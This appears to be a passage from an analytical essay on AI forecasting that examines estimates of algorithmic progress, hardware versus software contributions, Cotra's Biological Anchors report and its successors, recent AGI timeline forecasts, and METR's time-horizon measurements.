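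Language models have improved faster. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, making training about 22,000 times more efficient overall. That is far faster than Cotra assumed in her 2020 report. Physical compute grew by about seven powers of ten over the same period and efficiency by a little over four, so on a logarithmic scale physical compute supplied about 60% of the growth in effective compute.

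Several other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical essay from February 2026, compares it with a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold in *The Price of Progress* (2025). That paper took the fall in the price of using open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability directly and found that the compute required fell fivefold a year in one band of 12 models.

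The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It fits a line through the models that had used the least compute to reach each level, and it counts training after the main run. Some of these models probably learned from the outputs of larger ones, whose training compute is not counted. Models that imitate others with the least compute also improve faster than the most capable models, which have no better model to imitate.

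Developers also differ at any one time in how efficiently they use training compute. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4 and reached similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. At threefold a year, a factor of five is almost a year and a half of progress, so one company's advantage can easily look like a trend in an estimate based on a handful of models.

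### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the improvements that could explain a 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers with one improvement undone at a time, such as the rule for adjusting parameters or the way the network keeps track of word order. They then measured how much more compute the model needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9 because they overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts and better ways of cutting text into tokens brought the total to about 76.

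That leaves a factor of nearly 300 to explain. Most of it seems to come from replacing the LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one, because its errors fall faster as compute grows. If the avoidable error of an LSTM falls as C^(−α) and that of a transformer as C^(−β), with β larger than α, then

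f(C) = k × C^(1 − α/β),

where k is a constant. The gain rises with C even if nobody invents anything more. With compute growing about fourfold a year, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year, or slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series of models shows a constant twofold gain, from mixture-of-experts, and no growth at all.

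They extended their curves to the scale of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold gain from the transformer. Correcting the recipe for dividing compute between a larger network and more text added another 3.7-fold. Both changes matter more in larger runs. In total, they could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two changes supplied 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10^16 operations, the gain since 2012 might be just 20-fold, less than Moore's law would have delivered in ten years.

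The extrapolation is long, since their largest networks had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in either exponent changes the answer a lot. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The small-scale result is more reliable because they measured it directly, and a second experiment supports it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on each combination of published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With compute fixed at 10^19 operations, newer data contributed a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes a factor of 3.7. Together they give a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is faster than chips get cheaper but well below the usual estimate of threefold.

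Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that algorithmic progress depends little on bigger computers when a company compares each year's methods with the previous year's. In his invented example, a model trained in 2026 with 3×10^25 operations performs as well as the methods of 2025 would have with 10^26, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company limits the new methods to the 10^25 operations of the year before, the gain falls only to 2.5. This is compatible with the findings about LSTMs, because a single year of growth in compute adds little to the value of a new idea, while a decade of growth can make an old idea look like a long series of discoveries. Nobody outside the companies has the measurements needed to replace Davidson's invented numbers.

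### Old and new programs on old and new machines

Chess allows a cleaner test, because anyone can run an old program on a new computer. Moravec's record of chess ratings could not separate the contribution of faster machines from that of better programs. In the discussion of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano described an experiment that can, based on measurements by a researcher named Hippke. It compares Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016. Christiano avoided later versions of Stockfish because they contain a trained neural network, and he wanted to count only the computing done during a game.

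With the newer program, a competitor could have matched the 1995 champion while cutting computing costs by a factor of about 50. Running the old program on modern hardware would have cut them by a factor of well over 1,000. Software therefore contributed between five and six doublings, and hardware at least ten. Christiano added that investment in software had grown much faster than investment in hardware, which makes the software gain look even smaller.

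If the goal is instead to match the best programs of 2015, Fritz cannot practically do so on any computer, because each doubling of speed adds less to its strength. Nearly all the credit then goes to software, even though the measurements are the same.

In a hypothetical example, the old program is rated 2,500 on the old computer and 3,000 on the new one; the new program is rated 2,900 on the old computer and 3,700 on the new one. Someone who upgrades the computer first will credit 500 points to hardware and 700 to software, while someone who upgrades the program first will credit 800 to hardware and 400 to software. The total gain is 1,200 points either way, but 300 of them appear only when the new program runs on the new computer, and no measurement can determine whether hardware or software produced them.

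Charlie Steiner, a commenter, used a toy formula to show that the split between hardware and software can also change over time. In the formula, a program's rating is log(log C) + t, where C is compute, t is time, and software adds one point per unit of time. If compute grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The first term comes from hardware and shrinks over time, so hardware contributes more before t = 1 and software contributes more afterward. Steiner also noted that modern Stockfish beats historical programs on equal hardware, unless the computer is so old that it lacks the memory to load Stockfish.

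Training GPT-3 would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2008 ten years. If the compute needed to match GPT-3 has fallen threefold a year since 2020, the requirement by 2026 was about 4×10^20 operations, which that machine could have finished in five days, ignoring limits on memory and networking. At the 1.9-fold rate for small models, it would have needed eleven weeks. So by 2008 there was a computer fast enough to train something like GPT-3, but the methods and data were still missing. One of the big supercomputers of 1998 would still have needed at least four years at the faster rate and about seventy at the slower one. Moravec was right that hardware was a serious obstacle when he wrote, even for someone who knew the methods of 2026.

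### The price of a fixed score

Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to know when a machine of a given ability would become cheap. Since commercial language models appeared, it has been possible to check this by tracking the cost of a given test score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improved only 1.49-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips could explain about 16% of the decline.

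In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The price fell by a factor of 725, while chip prices fell by a factor of less than two.

This is the price of running a model, which depends on several things. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that costs less to run, so some of the saving depends on training compute that the price per question does not show. Companies also use their chips more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the capacity to run agents per unit of computing capacity rose about 1.8-fold. Profit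 margins also affect the price. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach it can briefly charge a premium. Investors' willingness to cover losses may also lower prices.

Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Progress* found a fall of five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from more than 21,000 posted prices and adjusted it for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that passes. The index is also sensitive to the choice of tests, and dropping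 benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed its rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year.

The 13-fold figure is therefore best read as the yearly fall in the price of passing particular tests, which drops much faster than the cost of getting work done. It still matters for a forecast built on a $1,000 machine, because when a fixed ability becomes affordable has depended far more on how developers use chips than on what the chips cost.

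### Data and experiments

The 12-fold gain from data in Patel and Han's experiment revives Hanson's point about knowledge. OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers could use scrapes of the whole web and train a separate program to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Newer data helped about equally whichever recipe the model used, so a laboratory in 2019 could have got most of this benefit without inventing a new network.

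*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar argument based on laboratories' spending. Two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently most of it from big AI developers. People therefore still supply much of the knowledge that the researchers in Hanson's objection worried about, though they now write examples instead of rules.

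Patel and Han warn against using their results to rank data above model research. They think model research helped mainly by making much larger runs possible, since networks and clusters break in new ways as they grow. Careful data selection may also matter less for a large model, which has room to absorb mediocre text. If they are right, their experiment overstates the value of data at the frontier and misses most of the value of better networks. It also leaves open whether text written by models can replace human text when the supply from the web runs out.

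Researchers develop better algorithms through experiments, which need computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the extreme case, in which the compute available for research is the only input to algorithmic progress. The paper adopts this as a plausible simplification and does not test it. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) provides some evidence by estimating the compute needed to develop 36 methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of the methods would have been possible on a single server with eight H100 chips. Among those that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, much more slowly than the compute used in training runs.

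Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. But half of the methods needed more compute than eight H100s provide, and eight H100s perform almost 10^16 operations per second, Kurzweil's 2005 figure for a human brain. A researcher in 1998 had about 500 MIPS. Hardly any of the ideas took little compute to discover by the standards of the 1990s, though many do by those of the 2020s. The work on LSTMs adds another difficulty, since an idea that helps only in large runs may look useless in a small experiment.

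Since 2024, developers have also improved models a lot by training them further after they have learned to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted unseen text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose by 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, along with problems whose answers a program can check, so it is largely a new way to use compute.

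The first stage of training has not stalled, either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code. The error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Larger training runs, better methods or more suitable data could each have caused this, and the error figures alone are not enough to distinguish them.

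### Necessary, pacing or sufficient

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithms and data contribute a further threefold gain each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table divides that growth, on a logarithmic scale, among spending, cheaper computing, and algorithms and data, using the earlier split between the first two. It also repeats the calculation with a lower and a higher estimate of the gain from algorithms and data.

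| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Cheaper computing | Higher spending | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (small models, fixed compute) | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| 3-fold (usual estimate) | 13% | 46% | 41% |
| 16-fold (low end of the catch-up estimate) | 8% | 29% | 63% |

Cheaper computing, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated, accounts for at most about a sixth of the gain in every row. The other two columns are less certain. They can never be exact because, as the chess experiment shows, part of the gain from algorithms depends on the larger runs, and the old algorithms could not have used much of the extra compute.

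Computing power alone is not enough to produce AI. A faster machine does not turn the chess program Fritz into Stockfish, and the supercomputers of 2008 did not produce a language model. Moravec had already given up the claim that computing power was sufficient when he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear.

Computing power still looks necessary, since someone in 1998 who knew everything that researchers know now would have struggled to train even GPT-3. But the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling, perhaps threefold a year. Yudkowsky said nobody could graph this moving requirement. Researchers have since graphed how fast it falls for abilities that machines already have, but we can't tell from this how much computing power the abilities they lack would need. The graph also gives no reason to treat 10^14 or 10^16 operations per second as a fixed threshold.

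Moravec's description of computing power as "the pacing factor" holds up fairly well for the years since 2012, if it refers to the compute developers actually used. If training runs had stayed at their 2020 size while methods and data improved by 1.9- to 3-fold a year, effective compute would have grown between a quarter and two-fifths as fast as it did, measured on a logarithmic scale. Methods would probably have improved more slowly too, because developers would have run fewer experiments. No other single input has grown as much as compute. The thesis is weaker for the decade before 2012, when large computers existed but most AI researchers had neither access to them nor a reason to ask for it.

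## A 2020 rerun of the method: the Biological Anchors report

Moravec and Kurzweil did not account for developers spending more or algorithms improving. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra did a similar calculation for Open Philanthropy that included both. Her draft report, which forecasters usually call Biological Anchors, became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. It is a second trial of compute extrapolation, and several of its inputs can already be compared with what happened.

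Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did and would probably have to be about as capable as a person. She kept the price trend in the earlier inequality, p(t) × D(t) ≥ R(K(t)), and added trends for the budget, D, and for how better methods lower the requirement, R. She still needed a starting value for R, which she based on biology, as the earlier forecasts had.

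### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, a range that contains both Moravec's 1998 figure and Kurzweil's. A value near the middle, about 10^15 FLOP/s, comes from assuming about 10^15 synapses, each passing on roughly one signal a second, and about one operation per signal. Cotra allowed for machines being ten times less efficient than brains, which raised the figure to 10^16 FLOP/s, the same as Kurzweil's 2005 estimate.

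Moravec and Kurzweil would have stopped there and looked up when such a machine became affordable. Cotra also wanted to know how much computation it would take to train the program that runs on it. Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, goes through the steps. At ten operations per parameter, a brain-sized network has about 10^15 parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3. Formulas fitted to past training runs then give the number of operations needed to train it. That number depends on the "horizon", roughly how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Each step up, from minutes to hours to years, multiplies the number of operations by a thousand.

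Cotra also tried three shortcuts. One counts the operations a brain performs while a person grows up. The second counts everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since neurons evolved: 10^20 animals × 10^5 operations per second × 10^16 seconds. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes vastly outnumber all other animals. The third assumes a network with only as many parameters as the human genome has, but with a long horizon.

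| Anchor | Operations to train, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Genome-sized network | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Combining anchors that span seventeen powers of ten was controversial from the start. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and his main criticism, in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of this "ecumenical" approach. Training GPT-4 later took about twenty times as many operations as the lowest anchor, the childhood figure, and did not produce transformative AI.

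Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years after that until it reached 1% of GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the required compute every two to three years. Together these assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post sharing the draft, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

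### How the inputs turned out

The hardware side of the forecast did remarkably well. By 2025, on Cotra's assumptions, a dollar would buy 4×10^17 operations, so the largest training run would use

4×10^17 operations per dollar × $10^9 = 4×10^26 operations.

Training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025. The run cost around half of what Biological Anchors had projected, but each dollar bought more than twice as much computing as projected, so the two errors partly cancelled. Still, the report's compute forecast was within about 25% of the actual figure, after the compute used in leading models had grown more than a thousandfold since GPT-3.

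Her forecast for algorithms was much worse. She expected the compute requirement to halve every two and a half years, a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, or fourfold between 2020 and 2025. The usual estimate of the actual gain is threefold a year, or about 240-fold over the same period. By that estimate, effective compute in 2025 was about 60 times higher than her forecast for algorithms implied.

Cotra had started from Hernandez and Brown's measurement for AlexNet but assumed slower progress, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) quotes her as writing that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Alexander thinks AlexNet's task was a misleading guide because researchers had already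 made most of the easy gains on it, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve.

The fullest check of these numbers concerns a successor to Cotra's model, which Tom Davidson, also writing for Open Philanthropy, published in 2023 and summarized in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He added the work that AI does before it reaches human level. In his model, AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and this earlier AI speeds up research and attracts investment. This feedback brought Cotra's median forward by about ten years, to 2043. The interactive version of the model gives 2040 for AI that could do all the work in the economy.

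In 2025 John Crox put newer data from Epoch AI into that interactive version. Drawing on this work, Alexander reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the error about algorithms accounts for around three quarters of that gap. Crox's post, *Takeoff speeds update*, puts the growth at about 12-fold and the model's original rate at about 2.5-fold. On those figures, the error about algorithms accounts for only a little over half of the gap, and faster growth in physical compute accounts for the rest.

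### One wrong input or two

Alexander concludes that Cotra's framework was sound but that one bad number spoiled the result. He writes that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox corrects it with Epoch AI's figures. But besides changing the growth rates, Crox lowered the effective compute that AGI requires from 10^36 operations to 2×10^32.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date for full automation |
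|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is Crox's average over three scenarios, all of which assume a lower requirement. Correcting only the growth rates in the model gives a date four or five years later than 2030.

Crox based the new requirement on the models of 2024 rather than on the brain. He estimated that the best of them had used about 10^27 operations of effective compute, and guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that automating all tasks would take a million times as much compute as automating 1% of them, and Crox used that ratio to work out how much more compute was needed. He says the 2.5% is "hard to ground empirically" and calls the new requirement the more debatable of his two changes.

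His other scenarios show how much the date depends on it. In one, the 2024 models could do 1% of the tasks, the distance is eight powers of ten and progress slows sharply, so full automation comes around 2035. In another, the models could do 10%, the distance is four and a half powers of ten and growth does not slow, so full automation comes by the end of 2026. This faster scenario is almost certain to fail, because less than a month of 2026 is left and no AI can do all of the economy's work.

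Alexander's account is therefore incomplete for Davidson's model. The second correction changed the requirement by a factor of 5,000, and Yudkowsky had said that nobody knew the requirement. Cotra's own model needed less correction. Her middle anchor was 10^33 operations with the methods of 2020. Two years of progress at threefold a year would reduce that to about 10^32, close to Crox's figure for the methods of 2022. Both figures are guesses, since nobody has trained an AGI and counted the operations, but their agreement means that Crox's second change mostly undid a choice of Davidson's.

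A simplified version of Cotra's calculation gives an estimate of how far the error about algorithms moved the date. It uses only the middle anchor, starts from her forecast for 2025, and has compute and algorithms improve at her rates, for combined growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Developers can then afford the training run around 2040. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year from 2020 and everything else stays the same, the date moves to 2030. Her full model has a later median because it spreads each anchor over a wide range and allows for all of them being too low, so the change in the date is more informative than the date itself.

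This supports Alexander's claim that correcting one number, the rate of algorithmic progress, would have brought Cotra close to today's forecasts. Correcting the growth rate of physical compute could also have done so. She expected that growth to slow to less than twofold a year by now. If physical compute instead grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025, and algorithms improve as slowly as she assumed, the forecast date is about 2034. A forecaster who got either rate wrong would have missed by several years.

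### Is so sensitive a model worth having?

Critics of Alexander's assessment answered that a forecast is not worth much if one neglected input can move it by decades. Rough estimates work when their errors are small and independent. If five factors are each off by a factor of about two, the product is typically off by a factor of four or five, because some of the errors cancel. Cancellation doesn't help when one factor could be wrong by many powers of ten. Errors in growth rates are especially dangerous because they compound. Over thirty years, the difference between 1.3-fold and threefold annual growth exceeds ten powers of ten, which is more than the distance from Cotra's forecast for 2025 to her middle anchor.

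People who tested the model at the time could easily miss this. In his 2022 review, Alexander changed the weights on the anchors, cut the maximum spending tenfold, slowed economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the inputs hardly mattered. But he had changed them all at once, and the faster algorithmic progress partly offset the changes that pushed the date later. Even his faster rate was only about 1.6-fold a year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, diagnosed the problem better. He guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and he called the model overconfident because it used single values for rates that were uncertain and could change.

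Some critics also suspected that Cotra had chosen her conclusion first. They thought a median about thirty years away sounded respectable, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep that median. Alexander replied that hardly any other study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little choice. A contributor to the discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that only Cotra's report, of three from Open Philanthropy on the subject, had a median of about thirty years. Davidson's gave a much earlier date and the other a much later one, which is mild evidence against the idea that the funder wanted a particular answer.

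Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objected that the model amounted to assuming that Moore's law continues. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even a rerun of evolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) similarly questioned whether compute would reach the highest anchors this century. The objection matters more for later dates. Between 2025 and 2052, Cotra's price trend makes computing about 1,800 times cheaper, and the forecast would fail without that. In the simplified calculation that ends in 2030, cheaper chips contribute only a factor of about four after 2025, while better algorithms contribute a factor of several hundred. Nostalgebraist's more important criticism turned out to be one made almost as an aside, that Cotra had based her forecast for algorithms on one paper about image classifiers.

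Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he concedes that the model treats computing power as though it were the only major obstacle, but he values it as a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that if developers will be able to afford an extremely wasteful way of building it by some year, they will probably have found that way or a cheaper one by then. AGI in 2030 would not refute this argument, because an upper limit allows for an earlier arrival. The argument does not defend the published median, though, because Cotra presented 2052 as a central estimate. An upper limit is also of little use to someone deciding whether to prepare for 2030 or 2050.

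### Reasoning models and effective compute

The remaining disagreement is about whether AI progressed in the way the model described. Alexander thinks it did. Developers built larger data centers, better algorithms achieved more with each operation, and the results followed fairly smooth trends. He acknowledges a change in 2024, when reasoning models began to use much more computing for each answer and the length of the tasks AI could complete grew faster. But he thinks the change was too small to be the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

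His critics think it was that kind of change. They estimate that GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the improvement must have come from something Cotra's model did not track. Others replied that longer reasoning gave a large one-time gain but soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers cannot keep multiplying it as they have training compute.

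A defender of the model can always count reasoning as algorithmic progress. In hindsight this is reasonable, because a reasoning model does more with the same training compute. But counting it this way makes the term so broad that almost any discovery would fit, and a forecaster in 2020 could not have predicted the size of this gain from an earlier trend. Crox left reasoning models largely out of his update, but noted that if they had raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, his fast scenario would be the most realistic.

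Forecasters have kept Cotra's use of compute but dropped the comparison with the brain. The AI Futures Model, which its developers describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still uses effective compute. But it uses METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete to estimate how much compute an AI needs to replace a company's programmers. Like Crox, its developers extrapolate from what machines can already do.

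### Why the simpler forecasts gave an earlier date

Unlike Kurzweil, Cotra included more spending and better algorithms, which both bring AI closer. Yet his date is 2029 and hers was 2052, mainly because she also included training, which makes the date much later.

Kurzweil's $1,000 machine performs 10^16 operations a second. To complete the 10^33 operations of Cotra's middle anchor in 10^7 seconds, or about four months, a machine has to perform 10^26 operations a second, ten billion times as many. Kurzweil left out this training requirement, but he also left out larger budgets and better algorithms. Crox expected the data centers that train the leading models of 2027 to cost about $10 billion, ten million times Kurzweil's budget. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, by then they will be about 2,000 times as efficient as in 2020. Together, the larger budget and better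 algorithms are worth a factor of about 20 billion, about twice the increase that training requires.

Kurzweil also overestimated how much computing $1,000 would buy, by a factor of nearly 60. But hardware budgets are growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms are improving threefold a year, which together make up that factor in about two years. So with Cotra's middle anchor, a calculation that includes everything Kurzweil omitted also gives a date near the end of the 2020s.

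The errors offset each other less well for Moravec. His lower brain estimate makes the gap between running and training a mind a hundred times larger, so in 2027 the omitted terms fall short of closing it by a factor of about 50. He expected humanlike machines in about 2038, which still leaves time to make up that shortfall.

The balance depends on an unconfirmed anchor. If the horizon is minutes or years, the balance is off by a further factor of a thousand in one direction or the other. An error of that size moves the date by only about three years when effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, compared with seven and a half years at 2.5-fold. Fast growth since 2020 has therefore reduced how far large mistakes about the brain can shift dates around 2030, including Kurzweil's and Moravec's, though neither predicted growth from these sources.

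Cotra's forecast went wrong because she counted all the compute needed for training but, by 2025, her model included only about a sixtieth of the gain from better algorithms. Although her calculation was more complete than Kurzweil's, her date will have been much further off than his if AGI arrives around 2030.

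## Does agreement on the date count as evidence for the method

Kurzweil's date will prove more accurate than Cotra's only if AGI arrives around 2030, which is still a forecast. Many people share that forecast at the end of 2026, but they disagree about what AGI means.

### Who expects what

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In November 2026, its members forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without any AI. They give chances of between 35% and 65% that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028, and so could automate all white-collar work.

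*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026, is more cautious. It defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people, finds a serious case for AGI by 2030, and puts the chance by 2035 above 50%. It also collects statements by the heads of the leading laboratories. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June that AGI was "only a few years out", and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We are, like, in the singularity now." All three need investors who believe claims like these, and their remarks are too imprecise to check later.

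In 2020, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, put AGI about fifty years away. By the start of 2025, they gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2031. AGI here means a single system that can pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, answer expert exam questions and solve programming problems.

The largest survey of researchers gives much later dates. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about machines doing every occupation, the answer was 2116. The survey predates reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to current opinion, but the 69-year gap shows that a forecast date means little unless the question's definition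 is given with it.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that a company prefers to all human researchers | Probably 2027 |
| The same | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI that can do any cognitive task an educated person can | 2029 |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | One system that passes four set tests | 50% by about 2031 |
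| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | AI better than people at almost all cognitive tasks | Over 50% by 2035 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same | Machines that can do every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Skeptics have also moved toward earlier dates. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, long argued that language models could not learn how the physical world works. He now expects AGI in "several years". In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy thought useful AI agents were a decade away, and two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to 80,000 Hours, even many skeptics now expect AGI within twenty years.

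The strongest remaining objection concerns work that nobody can check quickly. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming but hard in business strategy or choosing what to research. On this view, AI could become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain a tool in most jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks such obstacles could delay AGI until the late 2030s.

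### The weaker definitions

AGI has already arrived by the loosest standards. 80,000 Hours points out that GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams and solved Winograd schemas, puzzles about ambiguous pronouns that researchers once thought required real understanding. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's standard is stricter. His $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 requires two-hour interviews.

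AI models have quickly reached high scores on newer tests as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games.

Ordinary office work is harder for AI models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

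A judge could therefore say that Kurzweil's forecast came true in 2025 or still deny it in 2035, depending on how generously they read it. His emailed definition rules out the generous reading because it covers any cognitive task an educated person can do, including Hong's tasks.

### How METR measures progress

Many of the recent forecasts rest on METR's measurements, which began with Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The researchers paid skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and used the times of those who succeeded as a measure of difficulty. They then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve of the form

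chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how quickly success falls off, and H is the "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes. Nor can it do everything a person does in two hours, since the tasks are self-contained and a program can grade them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff.

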